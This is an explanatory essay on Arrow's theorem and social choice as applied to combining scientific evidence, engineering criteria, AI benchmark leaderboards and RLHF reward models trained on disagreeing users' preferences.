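Neutrality is not always reasonable. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics. Within one field, however, treating similar cases alike seems to be part of choosing on principle. Morreau leaves open whether real scientific theories vary enough for this theorem to apply.

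The same point limits Hurley's argument. Any three plans have one fixed ranking by number of lives saved, but a hospital will face many sets of plans, and together those sets may produce every pattern of rankings. If the hospital's rule depends only on how the criteria rank the plans, and not on what the plans are, an impossibility may arise even though the rankings within each set are fixed.

### Evidence and engineering

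Scientists also have to combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose clinical trials, animal experiments and laboratory studies each yield a ranking of three hypotheses about how a drug works. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Stegenga argued in 2013 that Arrow's theorem limits how well anyone can combine such rankings. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 by appealing to confirmational holism, the view that a hypothesis can be tested only together with other assumptions. If an experiment gives an unexpected result, for example, the hypothesis may be wrong or the instrument may be faulty. They argue that holism requires restricting the profiles a rule must handle, and that this restriction blocks Stegenga's argument.

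Their reply treats the difficulty of telling which assumption a failed prediction refutes as an advantage, though philosophers usually see it as a problem. For a researcher with three conflicting studies, however, it matters which profiles the restriction removes, because not every restriction on the domain avoids the impossibility, as Okasha observes about trade-offs between criteria.

In engineering, the main issue is whether scores are comparable. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 2000 that Arrow's theorem does not prevent engineers from combining criteria, while Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that it does apply to their decisions. Engineers usually have exact measurements, but these support Scott and Antonsson less than they seem to, because a measurement of mass doesn't show how much that mass matters.

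Suppose one bracket costs €40 and weighs 3 kg, and another costs €90 and weighs 2 kg. The lighter bracket is better for a satellite builder who would pay €1,000 to save a kilogram, and worse for a bench maker who would pay €5. Once the engineer knows how much saving a kilogram is worth, she can convert mass into money, add up the costs and rank any number of brackets. If she knows only that lighter and cheaper are both better, she can use the measurements only to rank the brackets by mass and by cost, and Franssen's worry is justified.

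### Training an AI towards several objectives

AI developers face the same problem when they want a language model to be both helpful and safe. A common approach is to score each response separately for each objective and train the model to maximise a weighted sum of the scores. The result depends on the scales:

| Response | Helpfulness, out of 10 | Safety, out of 1 | Sum | Sum with safety out of 10 |
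|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 14 |
| Q | 6 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 15 |

Changing the safety scale reverses the order of the responses, although the responses themselves are the same. Putting both scores on a ten-point scale doesn't make them comparable either. A one-point gain in safety might prevent a serious injury, while a one-point gain in helpfulness might save the user a minute.

Scores from reward models are especially hard to compare because these models usually learn from people's choices between two responses. A large difference in score then means that judges would prefer one response very consistently, not that the difference is important. Judges might nearly all agree about which response has better spelling but disagree about which gives more dangerous medical advice.

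A developer might standardise each criterion's scores by dividing them by their spread across a batch of responses. Like rescaling voters' ratings, this violates independence, because adding one extremely dangerous response to the batch shrinks the safety difference between P and Q and can reverse their overall order.

A threshold avoids the need for a common scale. The developers could rank every response that meets a minimum level of safety above every response that doesn't, and rank the responses within each class by helpfulness. This rule satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for scores, as long as the threshold has a fixed meaning. Neither objective is a dictator, because a response that fails the threshold ranks below one that passes, however helpful it is, and helpfulness alone ranks two responses that both pass. But the rule gives the model no incentive to exceed the threshold, so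 the developers have to decide what level of safety is enough.

### Ranking AI models

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and often combine the results into a single ranking called a leaderboard. In this case the models are the alternatives and the benchmarks take the place of voters. Two common methods are to average each model's scores and to average its ranks, and they can disagree:

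| Model | Maths | Coding | Facts | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 70 | 60 | **73.3** | 2.00 |
| Y | 60 | 72 | 62 | 64.7 | **1.33** |
| Z | 40 | 71 | 59 | 56.7 | 2.67 |

X has the highest average score because of its large lead in maths. Y has the best average rank because it comes first in the other two tests, though its leads of a point or two could easily be due to chance. If the maths test were marked out of 10 instead of 100, Y would also have the higher average score, by 46.7 to 46.3.

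Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would keep X first whichever way the maths test is marked. This method compares percentage gains instead of points, so it doesn't need a common unit, but it needs a meaningful zero, and the choice of zero can decide the result. A model that is right 90% of the time on one test and 50% on another has a lower product than one that scores 70% and 65%. If we multiply error rates instead, the first model does better, because 10 × 50 is less than 30 × 35.

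*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies Arrow's theorem to leaderboards that use only ranks. Many of these use the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. When there are no ties, this gives the same ranking as the Borda count, so it violates independence in the same way.

Suppose the 11 voters are 11 benchmarks that rank models A, B and C. B leads A by 13 points to 12. Someone then adds a weak model, D, which comes last on nine benchmarks. On the other two, which are among the five that rank A first, D comes second, between A and B. With four models, A gets 23 points, B 22, C 17 and D 4. Adding the last-place model has changed the leader, although every benchmark still ranks A, B and C in the same order.

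Zhang and Hardt tested seven leaderboards based on scores and eleven based on ranks. The more the models' order differed from task to task, the more the leaderboard could shift after changes that should not matter, such as adding weaker models or adding random errors to a test's answer key. Some relationship of this kind is unavoidable, since adding models can't reorder the leaders when their order is the same on every task. A leaderboard covering a wide range of abilities therefore calls for more caution, because its top places may depend on which other models are listed.

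### How often criteria conflict in practice

A more recent experiment treats measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used results for 23 language models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of the models formed a cycle:

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
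| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they searched many combinations of three models and three measures in each subject, the result shows that cycles are easy to find but not that a typical comparison contains one.

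Averaging the ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. In 44 subjects, adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of at least two of them. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it widened the gap between their speed ranks.

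The researchers then measured how often majority voting between the measures gave a consistent ranking. Across 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures, it did so in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The result depended heavily on what they combined:

| Three measures combined | Profiles that are single-peaked | Profiles where majorities give a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
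| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The ranking in the second row is consistent largely because accuracy is close to being a dictator, so the high figure offers only limited reassurance. The accuracy measures differ only in details such as how strictly they match the expected answer, so two of them will usually agree and outvote efficiency. Choosing which measures to include, and how many versions of each, is therefore a way of setting weights.

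Gordienko and colleagues recommend using the majority ranking where there is one. Otherwise, they recommend choosing the model that beats every other or, if there isn't one, reporting the top cycle as a shortlist. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, comparing seven methods by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Majorities gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner on another 21. The shortlist left out at least one method on 18 of the remaining 19. This procedure is sensible for choosing a model, but it doesn't always produce the full ranking that a leaderboard is meant to show.

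### Gaming a leaderboard

Developers can also raise a model's position by training it on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests a developer would need to train on to put a given model first. They assumed that training on a test is enough to bring the model to the top of it. The table gives the median across all the models they considered:

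| Leaderboard | Average score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: 22 models, 57 subjects | 16 subjects (28%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard: 4,507 models, 24 tasks | 13 tasks (54%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

One reason for the difference is that training on a test can lift a model's score far above everyone else's. The full lead goes into the model's average, but its win rate rises only with the number of models it overtakes. On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority gave less protection than the win rate, with a median of 12 tasks.

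The paper also proves that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the win rate. This gives little protection to a leaderboard with 24 tasks, since a computer can check all 17 million possible sets.

These figures are a good reason for designers to prefer the win rate if their main worry is that developers will train on the tests. But the calculation assumes a fixed list of models. A developer who can submit extra models has another way to manipulate the win rate, as A's developer could by submitting D.

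## What AI training does when users disagree

A developer who trains one language model on many users' feedback is applying an aggregation rule, perhaps without having chosen it. In RLHF, the developer combines people's preferences by fitting a reward model to their comparisons of pairs of responses. The reward model gives each response a single score, however much people disagree about it.

Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response x to response y depends only on the gap between their scores, r(x) and r(y):

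P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. This method treats disagreement as noise, as if everyone shared one scale and sometimes misread it.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose every user compares every pair of responses, and each response can have any score. Let p(x, y) be the share of users who prefer x to y. Fitting the model means minimising the loss

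L = −Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

summed over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, so for every x

Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where both sums run over the other responses y. The left side is x's Borda total divided by the number of users. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x also tied with itself, extends the right-hand sum to all the responses. The right side is then the same increasing function of r(x) for every x, so a response with a higher Borda total must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on tournament results.

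If the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB) are users and A, B and C are responses, the fitted scores are 0.62 for B, 0.50 for A and 0 for C. B comes first although seven of the 11 users prefer A. The model gets the majority wrong on two of the three pairs:

| Pair | Users who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 64% | 47% |
| B over C | 82% | 65% |
| C over A | 55% | 38% |

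Each prediction is about 17 points too low. To match the users' answers, the three score gaps around the cycle would have to be 0.56, 1.50 and 0.18, which add up to 2.25. But the gaps around a cycle of any three scores always add up to zero, so no set of scores can match the answers.

The last stage of training can magnify small differences in score. Developers usually penalise the AI for drifting from its original behaviour. The ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β measures how hard developers push towards high scores. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β = 1, the AI answers B 41% of the time and A 36%. With β = 10, it answers B more than three quarters of the time and C almost never.

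With free scores, RLHF therefore satisfies the same Arrow conditions as the Borda count. It accepts any profile, although a unanimous preference can make the best-fitting gap between scores infinite unless the developer penalises large scores. It always gives a ranking, satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator. But it violates independence, since A still overtakes B if the four BCA users move C to last place. Maskin would defend this because C's position gives evidence about strength of preference. The survey raises a different concern, that the Borda count favours responses nobody much dislikes over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

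### Majority labels

Some developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to the survey, the developers of many prominent systems have done this, treating the minority's answers as noise. If developers then fit an unconstrained score to each alternative, the scores give the same ranking as Copeland's rule, which ranks alternatives by how many pairwise majority votes they win. A, B and C each win one of these majority votes, so all three tie.

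This respects majority preferences when they form a ranking, but it still violates independence. After the four users move C down, A wins both its contests and B wins only one, so A now ranks above B instead of tying with it, even though no user changed their preference between the two.

### How often each answer appears

Each candidate is on an election ballot once, but in RLHF a language model usually writes the responses that people compare, and it may give the same answer many times in slightly different words. A response's place then depends on its chance of beating a response drawn from the model's mixture of answers. In the table, the 11 users' rankings stay fixed and only the frequency of each answer changes. A comparison between two versions of the same answer counts as half a win.

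| Share of responses that are A, B, C | A's chance of winning | B's | C's | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 53.0% | 56.1% | 40.9% | B |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 55.7% | 47.0% | 37.7% | A |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 50.5% | 39.3% | 52.5% | C |

Any of the three answers can come first, depending on what the language model tends to write. This is more worrying than the Borda count's weakness in elections, because duplicate answers can appear without anyone nominating them.

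Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a remedy that weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the comparison set. Near-copies of A therefore split roughly the region that a single copy would have had. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights, and the loss penalizes large scores. If people's preferences change only gradually between similar responses, adding a near-copy hardly changes any response's score.

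If the regions around A, B and C are equally large, this puts B first again. But someone still has to define closeness. A text-comparison program may rate two medical answers as almost identical when they differ only by the word "not" and give opposite advice.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently, since it has to score responses that nobody has compared. It calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that this constraint can make a reward model violate weak Pareto.

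They studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A small example based on theirs has four responses, two features and 11 users. Seven users rank the responses as the weights 1 and 3 would, and the other four as the weights −1 and 0 would:

| Response | Features | Seven users | Four users | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.70 |
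| X | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.43 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01, 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

All 11 users prefer Z to Y, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights, about 0.27 and 0.16, put Y above Z. Weights of 1 and 3 on the same features would rank every pair as the majority does, so the features don't cause the error. The users disagree about every pair except Y and Z, and those pairs largely determine the weights. Y and Z have nearly the same features, so ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

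Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When users disagree, training penalises large score gaps, and the fit prioritises the pairs that are most common or differ most in their features.

A gap of 0.002 would barely affect what the AI writes. But the theorem uses only the users' rankings, so a difference that is tiny in the features may matter a great deal to the users. The result also covers many losses besides Bradley–Terry's, including any strictly convex loss that is not at its lowest when the two responses have equal scores.

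Ge and colleagues showed that fitting a linear reward to majority labels makes it follow the majority ranking whenever some linear reward can produce that ranking. But this method, like every rule that outputs a linear reward and uses only the direction of each majority, sometimes reverses a unanimous preference. They designed a rule that keeps the first guarantee and never reverses a unanimous preference. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each user's own ranking.

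### What richer models and better data can fix

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward function. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, although the counterexample grows with the degree. Four responses are enough for linear rewards, and their construction for degree ten uses 112. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. They conjecture that it can also fail for transformers with a fixed architecture, the kind of network behind today's language models.

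Hollender and Kraiczy found that a better remedy is to change the comparison data. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, and the two responses are always the same distance apart, the best-fitting linear reward matches every unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody compared. If the distances vary, covering the directions evenly is not enough. The reward can still fail to match the majority's ranking when both conditions hold, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. With two groups of users, a reward that followed the majority would switch entirely from the first group's weights to the second's once the second group's share passed 50%, when a compromise might be better.

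They also suggest treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. With three principles, one response will often be better on all of them, whereas thousands of users will rarely all prefer the same one. A reward model that prefers a less helpful and more harmful response is plainly wrong.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) study how much a linear reward must change to satisfy these conditions. They add a separate correction to each response's score and find the smallest total correction that makes the scores match every unanimous preference and every majority preference, apart from some majorities dropped to break cycles. Such a correction always exists, and with m responses and a required gap of η between scores, the total never needs to exceed about ηm²/4. Some profiles need half of that.

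New responses have no corrections, so Nasipuri and colleagues also fit the linear part to make few mistakes by itself. They tested their method on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. The data contain 2,710 groups of five people, each of whom ranked four statements. In samples of 500 groups, an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences, while their method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%, respectively.

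The features could therefore express most of these preferences, but training with the ordinary loss didn't find the weights to do so. However, the test used the same comparisons for fitting and scoring, so it doesn't show which method would do better on new statements. The features also came from a fixed, general-purpose text encoder, whereas developers often train the features along with the scores.

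More detailed features can also increase a reward model's error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the model's avoidable error into two parts, one from failing to tell responses apart and one from cycles in users' preferences that no scores can fit. Finer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because a model that can't tell A from C can't register a cycle among A, B and C. In tests on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Developers still shouldn't choose coarse features to avoid cycles, because coarse features only hide the disagreement.

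### Training without a single score

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model to take two responses and predict what share of people prefer the first. The model doesn't reduce comparisons to scores, so it can represent a cycle. Two versions of the AI then play a game in which each tries to write the response people would prefer, and training aims for a version that no other version would beat on average.

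For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, the result is the maximal lottery. With the 11 users, the AI would give answer A with probability 7/11, C with probability 3/11 and B with probability 1/11. This avoids Arrow's theorem because it doesn't produce a group ranking. Language models already choose their words partly at random, so a lottery is less strange here than in an election.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that training should always choose the response that most people rank first, if there is one. RLHF doesn't guarantee this, because the Borda count can pass over a majority's first choice, as it did when three voters ranked the options ABC and two ranked them BCA.

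In practice, the developer can't list every response, so the AI trains against versions of itself and is penalised for drifting from its original behaviour. Exact duplicates don't disturb a maximal lottery, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that near-duplicates can, however close they are. It also cautions that some of the proposed links between these methods and social choice rest on preprints and are not yet settled practice.

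### How much welfare can be lost

Comparisons give little information about how much people care. Suppose each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(η × the difference in value), where σ is the logistic function and η measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With η = 10, someone who values x 0.1 more than y chooses x 73% of the time.

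Suppose a third of users value response P at 1 and Q at 0, and the rest value Q 0.11 more than P. The first group nearly always chooses P and the second chooses it a quarter of the time, so P wins half of all comparisons. P would also win half if every user were indifferent, so no amount of this kind of data can distinguish the two cases, even though users in the first case value P 0.26 more than Q on average.

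Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang calculated how bad the consequences can be, in results that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sets out. They divide the highest average value that any policy could achieve by the average value that the trained AI achieves, and take the worst case. For large η, the ratio is:

| Method | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|
| RLHF without a drift penalty | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
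| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method using one comparison per person | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee from such data. If we ignore terms that vanish only as η grows, then at η = 10 Nash learning gives users at least a fifth of the achievable value, while RLHF may give them a tenth or less. With a drift penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee when compared with policies that drift no further.

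The bounds assume everyone's values fit a common scale from 0 to 1, which is the interpersonal comparison Arrow wanted to avoid. They also assume everyone is equally reliable, the developer knows the exact share of people who prefer each response, and training finds the exact optimum.

A method with a better worst case can also do worse in other cases. With the ratings used earlier for the 11 voters, B totals 70, A 60 and C 40. RLHF chooses B and gets 70, while the maximal lottery averages 55. If the ABC users lower B's rating from 6 to 2, RLHF still chooses B and gets 50, while the lottery averages 54.

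### Cycles in real preference data

If people ranked responses at random, cycles would be almost unavoidable. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that with at least three people, the chance of a majority cycle somewhere approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are less chaotic. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had professional designers rank images from four AI models by nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Five designers judged each criterion on 80 prompts. For comparison, the researchers drew many samples of five people and four items from older data:

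| What people ranked | Cases | Cases with a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | Simulated | 21.1% |
| Films | 24,000 samples | 14.6% |
| Sushi | 20,000 samples | 10.7% |
| Photo-style AI images | 20,000 samples from 400 prompts | 6.0% |
| AI graphic design | 80 prompts for each of nine criteria | 6.2% to 15.0% |

The rate was clearly below the random one for only four of the nine design criteria. With five judges, one person's change of mind can reverse a 3–2 majority, so some of these cycles may have arisen by chance because the panels were small.

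Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common taste and were not divided into factions, but the low cycle rates are poor evidence for that. If three designers had one ranking and two had its exact reverse, the panel would be completely split into factions and would still never produce a cycle. A reward model trained on the panel's choices would learn the majority's ranking.

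Much less is known about cycles among people who compare text. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that few public datasets keep several people's separate judgements of the same responses. In PRISM, which records conversations between people and AI models, no two people rate the same item. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagree on 50.1% of them, so a majority label from the experts alone would depend on a tie-breaking rule about half the time.

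Developers who replace human judges with AI face a further problem, since even a single AI judge's preferences may not form a transitive ranking. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, includes a test of three older models as judges, in which GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%.

Most of the theorems in this section assume complete comparisons and an exact fit, but developers usually have only a few comparisons per person and stop training the network early. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. To find out how often a deployed reward model hides a cycle or reverses a unanimous preference, its developer would need to have several people compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, and keep each person's answers separate.

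## Choosing a route for an AI that serves many users

If no rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, perhaps nobody can align an AI with the preferences of everyone who uses it. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, reaches roughly this conclusion about RLHF. Mishra argues from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule for combining people's feedback is uniquely right, and from a theorem of Amartya Sen's that an AI cannot respect every user's private preferences at once. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, conclude from Arrow's theorem that no coherent definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial.

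That last claim is too strong. For the 11 voters (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB), the Borda count gives a consistent ranking, treats everyone alike and has no dictator. It gives up independence, which isn't on the list. Arrow's theorem makes alignment impossible only if all of these premises hold:

| Premise | Does it hold for an AI system? |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same response | Only where the developer sets one policy for all users |
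| People have complete rankings of three or more responses | Doubtful, since each person sees only a few |
| Any combination of rankings can occur | Probably, on open-ended questions |
| The rule uses rankings alone | Only if the developer asks for nothing else |
| The rule must produce a full ranking | No, since the AI only has to respond |
| The rule satisfies independence | Standard RLHF already violates it |
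| The rule satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator | Most developers would want this |

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection to using rankings, which is that a preference for career over family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. This is a good argument for asking people their reasons, but asking doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, because people with excellent reasons can still have rankings that produce a cycle when combined.

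Vincent Conitzer and colleagues answer the impossibility argument in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They say that a developer who has only rankings and wants no dictators or vetoes must weaken independence, which makes many rules available. In their example, 23 people rank three responses: 4 ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count elects C, instant runoff elects A and Ranked Pairs elects B, so the developer still has to choose a rule. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule along with the model, which is good advice even though the impossibility argument fails.

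### Whether everyone needs the same answer

The AI doesn't have to resolve many disagreements if it can give different users different answers. If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, each can be a dictator over her own conversations without harming anyone.

Sen's theorem shows where this can go wrong. Suppose Ann hates swearing and Bob enjoys it. The AI could swear with Ann only, with Bob only or with neither. Ann likes "neither" best, but she would rather put up with the swearing herself than let Bob enjoy it. Bob likes "Ann only" best, because he thinks it would do her good, then "Bob only", then "neither". If each of them controls their own settings, "neither" beats "Ann only" and "Bob only" beats "neither". But both prefer "Ann only" to "Bob only", so weak Pareto completes a cycle. (Mishra's own example, about what an AI should say of a political party, doesn't produce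 a contradiction. With the rankings given, one of the three statements satisfies both weak Pareto and the protected preferences.)

A developer can avoid the cycle by ignoring what Ann and Bob want for each other's conversations. This gives up weak Pareto, but only where people are meddling. It would be wrong to ignore the preferences of other people whom a conversation affects, such as when a user asks for help making a bomb.

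OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws a similar line. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Its hard rules, which no user can override, mostly forbid things like contributing to serious physical harm. Its defaults apply until someone changes them. The AI can generally mock a user who asks it to, and it may adjust its tone without a direct request, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when explicitly instructed. The defaults must still be chosen collectively, since some users will never change them.

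Personalisation also needs information about each user. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model that uses a person's features to predict how they would rate a response. Such a model may predict badly for someone with unusual views if few of the people who gave feedback resemble them.

A developer could instead build several AI systems, one for each country or for each group of people whose feedback is similar. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners that splits up because its members want different restaurants. They warn that this approach may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict.

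A single response can also present several views. The developer could use a rule to pick three responses that together represent what users want, and have the AI list them as typical answers. This works for a question about politics, but not when the AI has to act, because it can't both send an email and not send it.

### Whether users' preferences fit a pattern

A developer who must set one policy for everyone could use majority voting if users' preferences never formed a cycle. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide some evidence on whether this condition holds. They estimated individual preferences from four sets of real choices: who should receive a kidney, where donated food should go, whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem, and which language model response is better. In the kidney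 and food data, people mostly wanted the same things but differed in how strongly they wanted them, while in the trolley and language-model data they wanted different things.

This is encouraging for kidneys and food, since people who want the same things will tend to rank the options alike, but discouraging for chatbots. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features, which doesn't rule out cycles. Suppose three responses differ in two features, such as length and formality. If they don't lie on a straight line when plotted by those features, each of the six possible rankings results from some set of weights. If only one feature matters, and each user wants either more of it or less, there are just two rankings and majority voting can't produce a cycle.

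### Asking for more than one comparison

Developers could also try to learn how strongly people feel. In the earlier example of responses P and Q, a third of users strongly preferred P and the rest slightly preferred Q, but single comparisons couldn't distinguish that population from one in which everyone was indifferent.

Asking each person twice would reveal the difference, which no number of single answers can. Suppose the two answers are independent, perhaps because enough time has passed for people to forget the first. A person's two answers then agree 75% of the time in the divided population, but only 50% of the time if everyone is indifferent.

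However, how consistently a person answers depends on their reliability as well as the strength of their preference. A careful reader may be more consistent about something that hardly matters to her than a tired reader is about something important to him. Treating consistency as a measure of strength therefore requires assuming that everyone is equally reliable, which is an interpersonal comparison. Response times have the same weakness. People may choose faster when they strongly prefer one response, but they also choose faster when the text is short.

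The developer could also ask users which of three responses is best. Suppose half of all users rank the responses ABC and half rank them CBA. Every pair of responses then splits the users equally. The same is true if half rank them BAC and half CAB. Pairwise comparisons don't distinguish these cases, but a best-of-three question does, because B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the users in the second. The answers are still ordinal, so Arrow's theorem still applies, but they allow the developer to use rules that count first places.

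Ratings are the most direct method but also the easiest to abuse, because people can gain by exaggerating their ratings, as they can in elections. Using the median instead of the average only partly prevents this.

### Optimising for each person's welfare

If developers could compare how strongly different people hold their preferences, they could choose policies by their effect on everyone's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this when the AI repeatedly chooses between two responses.

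For each question z, let α(z) be the difference in features between the first response and the second, and let θₙ be the weights that user n puts on those features. Her gain from getting the first response instead of the second is then θₙ·α(z), the sum of the feature differences multiplied by her weights. If the AI gives the first response with probability p(z), her average gain compared with a coin toss is

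Uₙ = θₙ · ψ, where ψ is the average of (p(z) − ½) × α(z) over all questions.

The AI's impact, ψ, is the same for every user. Each user's welfare is a weighted sum of the parts of ψ, so finding the impact with the highest total welfare is a linear programming problem. The developer can also add limits, such as requiring that no user do worse than under a coin toss.

Suppose two questions come up equally often. Compared with the second response, the first is worth 3 points more to Ann on question 1 and 1 point less on question 2. For Bob, it is worth 1 point less on question 1 and 3 points more on question 2. If the AI always gives the first response, each of them averages half a point more per question than if it tossed a coin. Majority voting can't produce this solution, because the vote on each question is tied.

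Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several methods on the language-model data, which covered 2,387 people and described responses by 15 features. Maximising total welfare, learning by RLHF and following randomly drawn users each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a minimum level of welfare prevented anyone from falling below it, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. A small number of people accounted for this fall.

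A minimum can therefore work like a veto. If two people disagree about the only question, requiring that neither do worse than under a coin toss forces the AI to toss a coin. With many questions, the AI can make up for a person's loss on one with gains on another, so a minimum is less restrictive.

The method depends on having the right features and knowing which questions users will ask. It also estimates each person's weights from her own comparisons, so someone who answers consistently appears to care more. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the minimums.

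### Choosing a rule, closing the list or using chance

Developers who use RLHF have already relaxed independence, usually without deliberately choosing a rule for combining preferences. Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose a rule explicitly, have a jury rank the same set of responses, combine the rankings by that rule, and train the reward model on the result. In the running example, training with Ranked Pairs would lead the AI to prefer A, whereas ordinary RLHF would lead it to prefer B. The main drawback is that a jury of 11 needs 11 times as many rankings as a single judge.

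A developer can also avoid the need for a full ranking by closing the list of responses, so that nobody can add or withdraw one before the choice takes effect. Conitzer and colleagues describe an AI that writes several candidate responses to a prompt, predicts how a representative sample of people would rate them, and returns the winner. But the list depends on what the AI tends to write, and a second batch might produce a different winner. A list of written policies is easier to close, provided that people trust whoever wrote it.

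Developers could also use a lottery. Conitzer and colleagues think a lottery may be fairer on controversial questions, because any one answer will leave out something that matters to one side. If the AI follows a randomly drawn user, no user can gain by misreporting their preferences, just as no voter can when an election follows a randomly drawn voter. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, a single AI can reproduce the average effect of this lottery on every user's welfare, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

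The lottery ignores how strongly people feel, so Ann and Bob gain nothing from it in the two-question example. In the worst case it achieves almost none of the possible total welfare, though in the four datasets it lost only a limited share. RLHF has the same effect on average as drawing a random person's answer to each question, if the training questions match the ones users ask. This holds only while the AI chooses between responses with the odds that their scores imply, and not if the developer pushes it further towards high-scoring responses.

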